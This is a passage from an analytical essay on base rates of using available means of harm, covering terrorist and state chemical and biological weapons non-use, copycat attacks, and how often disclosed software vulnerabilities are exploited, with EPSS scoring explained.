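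*Toxic Terror*, a book of case studies edited by Jonathan Tucker, examines the opposite question of who does use these weapons. Its contributors studied twelve well-known cases and found too little evidence to count three of them as chemical or biological terrorism. Parachini, who wrote two of the studies, told Congress that in every case of actual use, the group had no outside constituency and its key members had a sense of paranoia and grandiosity. Such groups were not restrained by the fear of losing supporters, which matters most in the other accounts. The finding is plausible, but like the START percentages it leaves out groups that never considered such weapons, and these may include many paranoid sects with no outside supporters.

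The theories also don't readily explain why some groups held back. Bale and Ackerman argue that even a small chemical or biological attack might terrify people more than a bombing that killed hundreds. If so, we would expect groups that mainly wanted to frighten people to have used such weapons more often. Bale and Ackerman also find it hard to explain why left-wing groups in Cold War Europe, who hoped to provoke governments into repression, never tried a method so likely to succeed. Organisational habit may be the reason. The members knew how to rob banks and shoot officials, and perhaps nobody seriously proposed anything else.

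### Neglected methods that caught on

The best reason not to rely on a lack of past attacks is that habit and unfamiliarity can disappear quickly. Nearly everyone has been able to kill pedestrians with a vehicle since cars became common. A few people did so deliberately. In 1973 a young woman drove a lorry into a tram stop in Prague and killed eight people, and attackers in Israel used the method repeatedly. It remained rare in Western countries. Even after an al-Qaeda magazine recommended it in 2010, few readers tried it.

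Islamic State's spokesman made a similar appeal in September 2014, and a man ran down two soldiers in Quebec the following month, killing one. In July 2016 an attacker killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice. Vehicle attacks followed in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. The US Transportation Security Administration counted 17 vehicle attacks by terrorists worldwide from 2014 to April 2017, which killed 173 people, half of them in Nice. The method also spread to people with no sympathy for Islamic State. A white supremacist drove into protesters in Charlottesville in 2017, and in Toronto in 2018 a man who said he was angry at women killed ten people with a van.

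Potential attackers had by then seen the method work and heard a movement they admired praise it, while their ability to drive had not changed. Some of the increase was probably substitution, since police had made it harder to obtain explosives or travel to Syria, and a few of these men might otherwise have attacked in another way. But an analyst in 2013 who used the previous decade in Europe and North America to estimate the danger would have been badly wrong.

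Product tampering spread even faster. In the autumn of 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Shops had sold loosely sealed medicines for decades, and very few people had tampered with them. Within about a month the US Food and Drug Administration had recorded 270 suspected tamperings with various products, of which it judged only 36 genuine. Much of the apparent wave came from anxious customers and hoaxers, and some earlier tampering may have gone unnoticed because nobody was looking for it. Even so, 36 in a month was far more than the agency was used to.

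The copycats killed few people. Manufacturers quickly added tamper-evident seals, and Congress made tampering a federal crime in 1983, though poisoned capsules killed again in 1986 and 1991. Defenders had an affordable remedy for most of the danger, whereas cities have found it harder to protect all their pavements from vehicle attacks.

Other groups do not always copy a new kind of attack. After the Tokyo attack, some experts expected other groups to imitate Aum. Writing about a decade later, Bale and Ackerman found no significant spike in incidents, though they saw signs that some groups were planning such attacks. The anthrax letters inspired many hoaxes, which need only an envelope and harmless powder, but no comparable attack. Difficulty probably explains why some attacks are copied and others are not. Almost anyone can carry out an attack with a lorry, while an admirer of Aum would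 still have needed chemists, money and a place to work.

### What past non-use says about the future

Even an accurate average from a quiet period can give a poor forecast, because of the imitation that Bostrom warned about. Suppose that a neglected method leads to one attack every ten years on average, but that after the first attack imitators carry out three a year. The chance of no attack in the next decade is e^(−1), or about 37%, but the expected number of attacks is about 12, compared with one if nobody copied the first. A long quiet record would help an analyst estimate the rate before the first attack, but not the rate of imitation after it.

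How much comfort to take from non-use therefore depends on what was holding people back and how easily that could change.

| Case | Most likely reason for non-use | What could have ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's subway plan | A leader decided against it, if the attackers were ready at all | A different leader, or a cell that did not ask permission |
| Tamil Tigers after 1990 | Poor results and the risk of losing supporters | A severe shortage of other weapons |
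| Container in Moscow | It was more useful as a threat | Threats that no longer had any effect |
| Medical sources in Mosul | The group apparently did not know where they were | One informed employee |
| Aum's biological weapons | No dangerous strain and no competent staff | Better materials and better scientists |

Better technical advice, whether from a person or an AI model, would have made little difference in the first three cases, where the leaders seem to have considered using what they had and decided against it. It might have mattered more in Mosul. It might also have exposed Endo's mistakes, though Aum would still have needed a dangerous strain.

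Parachini observed that the groups with the fewest restraints also tended to be amateurs, whose isolation and grandiosity made them bad at technical work and at staying together. This gives some support to Amodei's view that the same person has rarely had both the ability and the motive. But isolation also left these groups with nobody to tell their leaders they were wrong, and a sect that had ignored its own better-qualified members might well ignore a chatbot too.

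## State biological weapons programmes and the weapons they never used

States have had far more money, scientists and time for biological weapons than Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda had, and a few built working arsenals. Most of those arsenals went unused, but Japan used disease against Chinese cities and villages for several years.

Seth Carus, a scholar at the US National Defense University, has made the most careful count of these programmes. In *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, Carus (2017) checked published lists of suspected programmes against the evidence behind them. He found evidence that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a programme, with none active in 1920 and perhaps eight in 1990. He also identified 18 countries that never had one. Most programmes were small and crude, and many did not last long.

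| Programme | Approximate dates | Size | Usable weapons? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1928 to at least 1992 | 65,000 staff | Yes | No confirmed use |
| Japan | 1932–1945 | About 3,000 staff at its main unit | Yes, though crude | Yes, in China |
| United Kingdom | 1940–1957 | Small | Yes, against cattle | No |
| United States | 1943–1969 | About 3,900 staff at its wartime peak | Yes | No |
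| Iraq | 1974–1978 and 1985–1991 | Small | About 180 filled bombs and warheads of doubtful quality | No |
| Rhodesia | 1975–1980 | A handful of people | Crude poisons | Yes, against guerrillas |
| South Africa | 1981–1993 | Small | Devices for assassination | Reportedly, against individuals |

These seven programmes ran for just under 150 years in total, and Japan and Rhodesia used their weapons in about eight of those years. That is a use rate of roughly 5% per programme per year, far higher than anyone suggests for individuals with dangerous skills. But the rate depends heavily on which programmes are counted. The Soviet programme accounts for more than 40% of the years, and leaving out Rhodesia would nearly halve the rate. Historians also tend to pay more attention to programmes that killed people, so a list of well-known programmes probably over-represents those that did.

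The rate also depends on what counts as use. If sabotage and assassination count, about 17% of Carus's 23 states used their weapons at some point: Japan, Rhodesia, probably South Africa, and Germany, which infected animals in the First World War. If only large attacks in a war between states count, Japan is the only clear case, and the rate is about 4%. Carus (2015) found in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some supposed uses never took place and that others rest on poor evidence.

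None of these rates includes the many countries that had good microbiologists and never tried to make a weapon. Whether a country started a programme sometimes depended on one enthusiast finding a sponsor, which a survey of laboratories would not have revealed. The army doctor Shiro Ishii lobbied his superiors in Japan for years, according to a teaching page from ATSU, an American medical university. Gould (2005), in *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*, concludes that one man, Wouter Basson, drove the South African programme. In Rhodesia, where a white minority government was fighting African nationalists, a medical professor named Robert Symington proposed the idea and the intelligence service took it over, according to Small Wars Journal (2025).

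### Japan's attacks in China

Ishii's organisation, usually called Unit 731 after its main branch in Manchuria, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Several countries had secret programmes during the war, but Johnson (2021) notes that only Japan and Nazi Germany used humans as research subjects.

Between 1939 and 1942, Japanese units spread disease among Chinese soldiers and civilians. This was the most extensive use of biological weapons in history, according to *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017). Almost all the known victims of such weapons were Chinese people who died in these operations.

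Nobody knows how many victims Japan's biological attacks in China claimed. Estimates range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, because the Japanese destroyed records and because epidemics were already common in wartime China, so doctors often could not tell whether the enemy had caused an outbreak.

The weapons also killed Japanese soldiers. In 1944, a Japanese prisoner told American interrogators he had seen figures showing that more than 1,700 Japanese troops had died after entering an area their own side contaminated in 1942. This is one man's account, but the danger it describes made many officers elsewhere reluctant to use disease on a battlefield.

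Japan used biological weapons in China but not against the United States. Officers proposed such an attack late in the war, but senior commanders reportedly rejected the idea, partly because they expected retaliation. Japan had the same scientists and much the same government in both cases. The obvious difference was that the United States, unlike China, could retaliate in kind or more severely.

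Rhodesia's victims could not retaliate in kind either, and its government was short of soldiers and losing the war. *Book Review* (Carus, 2018), which covers Glenn Cross's history of the programme, describes a small team that used crude methods and relied on commercially available poisons, mostly chemical, instead of military agents. Cross's preferred estimate is that the team killed 1,500 to 2,500 people, not counting civilians who came across the poison by accident. By this estimate, it killed more enemies than the American and Soviet programmes did.

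### Nixon gives up a working weapon

The United States started its programme in 1943, when it feared that Germany was well ahead. American planners considered destroying Japan's rice crop, but the war ended first. Until 1956 official policy allowed biological weapons only in retaliation. After that it allowed the president to order their first use, but no president did so in the next thirteen years, even in Vietnam. *Germs*, a 2001 history by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, describes a military plan to use a disabling but rarely fatal mixture in an invasion of Cuba that never took place.

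By the late 1960s, large trials had convinced many of the scientists involved that the weapons would work. Yet on 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced them. In *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history of the programme, Jonathan Tucker remarks that Nixon ended it just as 25 years of effort had come to fruition. Nixon extended the ban to toxins the following February, and the army destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

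Nixon said publicly that biological weapons were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. His officials had other reasons for ending the programme. The army could not reliably predict the result of an attack, which would depend on the weather and the victims' health, and the delay before people fell ill made disease useless for stopping an advancing enemy. The administration also wanted to quieten criticism of its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officials worried that American success would show poorer countries how to obtain a cheap weapon of mass killing, when the United States already had an expensive one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the programme.

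Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled asking him about the loss of a deterrent. Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." He was still as willing to kill on a huge scale but thought he had a better weapon for it, so his decision to give up biological weapons is weak evidence of how a state without nuclear weapons would choose.

Nixon's order left some of the US capability in place. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA employee had kept a small store of toxins. US defensive laboratories also kept staff who understood biological weapons. If the FBI is right, one of them sent the anthrax letters in 2001.

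American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint either. The two countries negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the development and possession of such weapons. During those negotiations, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

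### Iraq's filled weapons in 1991

Iraq came closer to using its biological weapons than the United States did. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, it filled 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents and moved them to sites from which its forces could use them. Iraq eventually gave these numbers to UN inspectors, who doubted much of what it declared but confirmed that such weapons had existed.

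Saddam Hussein had already used chemical weapons many times against Iranian troops, and in 1988 against the Kurdish town of Halabja, where up to 5,000 people died. At a meeting in January 1991, he told officials to have the biological and chemical warheads ready in case he ordered an attack. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found a recording of the meeting. Iraqi officials also told the UN inspectors that commanders had standing permission to fire the warheads if the enemy struck Baghdad with nuclear weapons.

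In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's government had biological weapons ready to use and a record of mass killing, and it was certain to lose. Yet the dozens of missiles it fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia all carried conventional warheads.

The usual explanation for why Iraq did not use its biological weapons is that it feared nuclear retaliation. On 9 January 1991, the American secretary of state, James Baker, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and warned of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Aziz later told Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN inspectors, that Iraq had held back because it understood this as a nuclear threat.

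Aziz's account is good evidence, but he had an interest in making his government look rational and its enemies look menacing. The American warnings also covered the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq set more than 600 wells on fire anyway. Perhaps Saddam believed only part of the warning. The quality of the weapons may also have mattered, because inspectors thought them crude and unlikely to spread their contents well. The American-led coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so Saddam never faced the situation he seems to have been saving the weapons for.

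### Poison gas in the Second World War

Poison gas is a larger test of these explanations, because several states had large stocks of it and fought each other for years. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Governments expected it to be used again, this time on cities, and by the start of the Second World War Britain had issued about 38 million gas masks to its people. Italy had used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, but the major powers in Europe did not use it against one another's armies or cities during the war, even when they bombed those cities.

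Deterrence explains a good deal of this. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if an enemy did. Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies had not discovered, and could have used them to great advantage. When Hitler asked about them that year, the industrial chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, and his mistake may have helped prevent a gas war.

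The same government murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers, so it had no moral objection to gas that would have protected Allied soldiers. Those soldiers, however, belonged to armies that could retaliate.

Deterrence explains some other decisions less well. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches, even though the Luftwaffe could have gassed British cities in return. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against the United States, and some American officers wanted to use gas on the Japanese-held islands, where defenders in caves and tunnels were killing thousands of marines. Roosevelt refused, and his successor, Harry Truman, did not use gas either, although he did use two atomic bombs.

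In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Before the war, governments had hoped to limit all three, but only the restraint on gas held. Legro attributes the difference to the culture of each military service, by which he means its settled view of how to fight. He argues that each service prepared for the weapons that suited its view. British airmen believed in bombing, and German submariners in attacking merchant ships. Few officers on either side saw gas as part of a proper war of movement, so the armies trained little with it and were not ready to use it when politicians asked.

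In July 1944 Winston Churchill told his military chiefs to consider, in cold blood, whether to drench German cities with gas. They advised against it, and he dropped the idea with some irritation. Legro's theory explains the chiefs' reluctance well, although the planners also argued on practical grounds that gas would slow the Allied advance in France and invite attacks on Britain.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price asks why gas was stigmatised when shells and fire caused similar suffering. He traces the stigma to an international ban agreed at The Hague in 1899, before any country had a useful gas weapon it would want to keep, and to a later belief that civilised countries did not use gas on each other. That belief gave little protection to Ethiopians or Chinese, whom their attackers did not regard as equals. The taboo made using gas seem a separate and drastic step that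 leaders had to decide to take, whereas they could increase ordinary bombing gradually. Price does not claim that the taboo was the only restraint.

### What held states back

A target's ability to retaliate seems the best single predictor of restraint. Japan, Italy, Iraq and Rhodesia all used poison or disease against people who could not reply in kind at the time, and Japan and Iraq withheld it from enemies who could do worse in return. Retaliation cannot explain every case, since the United States did not use gas on Japan in 1945 or biological weapons in Vietnam. Doubts about usefulness help to explain both decisions, and the taboo against such weapons probably does too.

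Doubts about military usefulness are easier to demonstrate for biological weapons than for gas. Armies want to hit a chosen target at a chosen time, and an infection takes days to act and may spread to the attacker. The Soviet Union still spent heavily on biological weapons for two decades after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. These drawbacks also matter less to a state that wants to terrorise civilians or kill one person without being caught.

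The taboo is the hardest explanation to test. Leaders, like members of violent groups, may say they held back on principle when they were actually afraid. A leader who has absorbed the taboo may also never ask for the option, leaving no request for historians to find in the archives. Price's best evidence is that officials treated gas as a special case even when they had no reason to fear retaliation.

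Few of these restraints would affect an individual. A lone attacker has no capital city to lose, no general staff committed to established ways of fighting and no standing among other governments. A person who wants to die, or to kill at random, may not care that the weapon is hard to aim. But states also have reasons to attack that individuals lack, such as avoiding a disastrous defeat in war. The record of states is therefore a poor guide to how often a disturbed scientist would attack, and relying on it could produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

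### Weapons that money could not buy

Some of the non-use was due to poor results rather than restraint. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, examines why well-funded programmes with trained staff and suitable materials so often produced little. She compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's and draws on interviews with former weapons scientists.

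She answers that the work depends on tacit knowledge, some of which belongs to a team rather than to any one member. When Soviet managers wanted a new plant to produce a weapon that another plant already made, they had to send experienced people as well as documents, and the work still took years. The American programme did better partly because its scientists could share results and learn from engineers who worked nearby.

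Secrecy made matters worse, because a secret programme often splits its staff into small groups that are not allowed to talk to each other, and it cannot easily hire the best specialists or ask outsiders for help. Fear had a similar effect in Iraq, where scientists risked punishment for reporting failures and so had good reason to exaggerate. South Africa's programme ran for twelve years through front companies under Basson's loose supervision and never produced a biological weapon fit for battlefield use.

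An intelligence analyst who counted Iraq's fermenters and doctorates would have overestimated what Iraq could do. Far fewer states were able to use a sophisticated biological weapon than had a programme. Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union clearly had that ability, though even Japan's weapons were crude. If only five or six of Carus's 23 programmes had a dependable weapon, and one of those states used it on a large scale, the use rate is one in five or six rather than one in 23.

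Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest for the ambitious weapons that armies wanted. Rhodesia needed very little tacit knowledge to poison food and clothing. Her cases also predate modern biotechnology, which lets buyers order more of the work from suppliers. She argues that new techniques bring new practical skills that people still have to learn. This is plausible, but five cases from the last century cannot settle it. They also cannot show how much an AI model could help with those skills, which the laboratory trials try to measure.

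The better-run programmes also had fatal accidents. In 1979 an accident at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and killed at least 66 people. Nobody had decided to use the weapon, so a use rate excludes these deaths even though the programme caused them.

### Estimates that were too low

Western intelligence agencies suspected after Sverdlovsk that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but they had little idea of the scale of its programme, which had existed since 1928. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describe a workforce of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has undertaken.

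The scale of the Soviet programme became clear only after October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. According to Leitenberg, the expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of its plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Many of the institutes looked civilian, so even an observer who knew about them could have thought they made vaccines.

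Western leaders raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to close it, but left its military managers in their jobs.

Leitenberg had Politburo papers and many interviews to draw on, but he still cannot say what the Soviet leadership meant to do with the weapons, against whom or in what circumstances. He infers from the delivery systems that the likely targets were in Europe and China. Those systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence for the often reported intercontinental missile with a biological warhead. Historians have found no plan for using the arsenal, the largest of its kind in history. A plan may be in archives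 that remain closed, or the officials who ran the programme may have kept it going largely because it already existed.

Many Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had secretly continued its programme after 1969, partly because the FBI and the US Army fed them false information. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have led the Soviet Union to produce much more anthrax. But Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not cause the decision to break the treaty. The two judgments are compatible, since a false belief could have enlarged one part of a programme that would have gone ahead anyway.

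### Estimates that were too high

The Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. They built their own biological weapons partly because they assumed that a country with such good scientists and such a ruthless government must be doing the same. But Hitler had forbidden offensive work, and German research remained small. Britain prepared five million cakes of infected cattle feed to drop on Germany in retaliation for a biological attack, and destroyed nearly all of them after the war.

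Accusations could also be deliberate lies. In 1951 and 1952, North Korea, China and the Soviet Union accused the United States of using germ warfare in Korea. Leitenberg (2019) shows that the charges were fraudulent, using Soviet archival documents that came to light in 1998. Someone who trusted the diplomatic record would have counted a large attack that never happened.

Western agencies both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme within a dozen years. Before and during the Gulf War, they knew little about it. For four years after the war, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. It admitted filling them only in August 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. It said it had secretly destroyed them in 1991.

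American analysts had been fooled before and were determined not to let it happen again. In October 2002 they wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgment, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and that most parts of its biological programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. UN inspectors then found no such programme in more than 700 inspections, and the American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles.

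Much of the analysts' evidence was bad. Their account of mobile weapons laboratories depended heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made up his story. Inquiries by the Senate in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 also faulted the analysts' reasoning, which started from the belief that Saddam wanted these weapons and was hiding them. The analysts counted a factory that could do either civilian or weapons work as part of the programme, and they took a lack of evidence as proof of how well he was hiding it.

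In effect, the analysts inferred a capability from a presumed intent, but wanting weapons did not mean that Saddam had them. They were partly right about the intent. The searchers concluded that he hoped to resume some weapons work once the UN lifted its sanctions, though they found no plan to revive the biological programme. He had also left his enemies unsure whether he had weapons, mainly because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was.

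Much the same happened in the smaller case of Cuba. In 2003 the State Department said that Cuba had at least a limited effort to develop biological weapons, apparently based on defectors' reports and the country's advanced biotechnology industry. By 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, the department reported that the available information did not show any banned activity.

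### What the US government says now

In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) says that the threat from chemical and biological warfare capabilities continues to grow. It expects governments to keep modernising and expanding their weapons of mass destruction because of the threats they perceive and their competition with other states. This is the security dilemma again, and it suggests that the agencies see fear as well as aggression behind the programmes. The general statement about growth does not include a probability that any state will use a biological weapon.

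The most detailed public judgments come from the State Department's yearly review of other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. The April 2025 edition (State Department, 2025) has separate entries under the Biological Weapons Convention for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The department was most definite about North Korea, which it says has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, as Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reported. In recent years it has also judged that Russia maintains an offensive programme. It was more cautious about China, and the Washington Times (2025) summarised its finding as continued military research, with help from AI, on biology and toxins that could have weapons applications.

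The Iraqi and Cuban cases are reasons to treat these statements with some care, but the Soviet case is an equally good reason not to dismiss them. Outsiders cannot settle the Russian case because three military laboratories from the Soviet programme have remained closed to them. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. Leitenberg found the remark very troubling, and noted two years later that Putin had neither withdrawn nor explained it. The remark is evidence of interest, but it does not establish that Russia has a programme, let alone that it plans to use such weapons.

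If the department is right about North Korea, that country has had some biological capability for about sixty years without a confirmed biological attack. It has been less restrained with chemical weapons, and in 2017 its operatives used a nerve agent to kill the ruler's half-brother, Kim Jong-nam, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Toxins may also suit assassination. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) notes that European governments reported at this year's Munich Security Conference that a potent frog toxin had been used. A single poisoning is hard to trace and unlikely to provoke a war, so the considerations that kept states from using large arsenals apply to it much less.

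## How often disclosed software vulnerabilities are exploited

Software flaws provide the largest body of data on how often people use an available means of harm. The public catalogue of these flaws had more than 318,000 entries by June 2026, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement from Empirical Security, a company that forecasts attacks. By comparison, the records of terrorism and state weapons development cover a few hundred plots and 23 programmes. Criminals and spies anywhere can read the catalogue, and security companies record which of the flaws they use.

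These rates measure the share of flaws that at least one attacker has used, so a rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of the people able to attack do so. One gang may have used a flaw ten thousand times while thousands of skilled people read about it and did nothing.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its maker did not intend, such as read private files or run their own commands. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker, who writes a fix, called a patch. Disclosure means publishing the flaw, which normally gets a numbered entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue. The entry names the product and describes roughly what an attacker could do.

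An attacker also needs exploit code, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Researchers sometimes publish a simple version, called a proof of concept, to show that the flaw is real. Exploitation "in the wild" means someone has used the flaw in a real attack. Attackers use some flaws, called zero-days, before a patch exists. They also use many flaws after the patch is out, because owners often install patches late or never.

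Few disclosed flaws have public exploit code. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found a public proof of concept for 2.6% of the 63,862 CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025. Some of what looks like exploit code is worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how the security company VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups between January and mid-August. Its researchers often found AI-written fakes, and their most common reason for rejecting a project on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. The public supply may therefore overstate what attackers have, because some of it is fake, or understate it, because attackers also write code they never publish.

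### How the Exploit Prediction Scoring System works

For years most organisations decided which software flaws to repair first by their severity, usually measured with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it would be to exploit and how much harm that could do. It describes capability, and its designers did not intend it to measure how likely an attack was. In 2019 the US government nevertheless ordered its agencies to repair every flaw with a high or critical CVSS rating.

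The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw at the 95th percentile, which has about a 90% chance of being exploited in that period and a higher score than 95% of other flaws. Most flaws have very low scores, so one that ranks above 90% of the others may still be unlikely to be exploited within 30 days.

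The first version was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, took 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 and checked attack records from four security companies. Attackers had exploited 921 of them, or 3.7%, within twelve months of publication. The team then fitted a formula that adds up weights for 16 features of a flaw and turns the total into a probability:

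probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The total starts at −6.18. The following example uses the team's weights for an imaginary flaw, adding one feature at a time.

| Feature added | Weight | Total so far | Chance of exploitation within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three web references in its catalogue entry | 1.40 | −4.78 | 0.8% |
| Microsoft made the software | 2.44 | −2.34 | 8.8% |
| Attackers can run their own code, from a distance | 0.80 | −1.54 | 18% |
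| Someone has published exploit code | 1.50 | −0.04 | 49% |
| A ready-made attack toolkit includes the code | 2.00 | 1.96 | 88% |

The Microsoft weight probably reflects how many machines run the company's software and how long attackers have studied it. A flaw that attackers can use only from the machine itself gets a negative weight.

Few flaws have all these features. Of the 283 flaws in the study for which a toolkit contained working exploit code, the four companies detected attacks on 37%. Most therefore went a year without a recorded attack, even though working code was already available. Attacks can also lead to exploit code, since people write it for flaws that criminals are already using.

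Later versions of EPSS use machine learning with well over a thousand features, and they forecast 30 days ahead instead of twelve months. The developers test each version by comparing its scores with the attacks recorded in the following 30 days. In Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, repairing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more meant repairing 50.7% of all flaws, and this covered about three-quarters of those that attackers then exploited. Choosing flaws by EPSS score gave about the same coverage while repairing only 6% of them.

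A forecast based on past use thus worked as well as a rule based on capability, with about an eighth of the work. American policy has also moved in that direction. Under a 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agencies are to set priorities by risk, and evidence of real attacks is one of the reasons to patch within three days.

### Why published rates run from 0.2% to 6%

Three organisations counted newly exploited flaws in 2025 and got very different totals. Google's analysts recorded 127, as Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that CISA added 245 to its official list of known exploited vulnerabilities and VulnCheck added 884 to its own. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* reports 48,185 CVEs disclosed that year, so the three totals are equal to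 0.26%, 0.5% and 1.8% of the number disclosed.

The attackers and the software were the same in all three cases. CISA mostly lists serious flaws in products that federal agencies use, while VulnCheck gathers reports from more than a hundred organisations and includes many small website add-ons. Other published rates also differ in which flaws make up the total and how long attackers had to exploit them.

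| Source | Flaws that attackers used | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's figures in Markovic | Those its analysts observed, January to August 2026 | CVEs disclosed in those months | 0.23% |
| VulnCheck | 495 new to its list in the first half of 2026, whatever their age | CVEs published in those months | 1.4% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 921 attacked within 12 months of publication | 25,159 published in 2016–2018 | 3.7% |
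| Empirical Security, all flaws | About 12,000 attacked in a typical month | About 239,000 with severity scores | About 5% |
| Empirical Security, severe flaws | Those attacked in the following 30 days | Those with a severity of 7 or more | About 6% |

The monthly figures are high because attackers keep using old flaws. Empirical Security counts a 2017 flaw that criminals still try every week in each month's total, whereas VulnCheck added it to its list only once. All of these rates are correct, but someone who wants to know how likely a new flaw is to be attacked within a year should use a figure like the one from Jacobs and colleagues, which takes its numerator and denominator from the same group of flaws.

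VulnCheck's 1.4% does not meet that condition, because 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year and so were not among the new CVEs in the denominator (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, does not divide one count by the other, partly because many more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which makes the catalogue grow even if programmers make no more mistakes. The ratio can still show whether attacks keep pace with disclosures, but it is not the chance that a particular flaw will be exploited.

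Older estimates were higher. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites studies estimating that attackers exploit roughly 15% of disclosed vulnerabilities, and a smaller share of recent ones.

### More flaws, but few more attacks

AI has made flaws much easier to find, so 2026 is a natural test of whether attackers exploit more of them when more are available. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly listed exploited flaws rose only 10%. The ratio of newly listed exploited flaws to new CVEs fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

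The ratio fell only because the catalogue grew, not because attackers became less active. They attacked about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in comparable half-years of 2024 and 2025. If attackers had been short of flaws, this number should have risen with the supply. Something else seems to have limited them, perhaps the time it takes to write exploits or to make money from victims.

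The number of disclosed vulnerabilities has kept growing since. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs by September and that experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year. In an autumn summary, Empirical Security says that disclosures have more than tripled this year and that the number of exploited flaws has not grown as fast. A November study for Microsoft, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), also found exploitation concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws.

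### Flaws that AI found

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower. A standard way to put a 95% confidence interval around a small proportion is Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of flaws and *z* is 1.96:

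[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.0132 and *n* = 1,061, it gives a range of about 0.8% to 2.2%.

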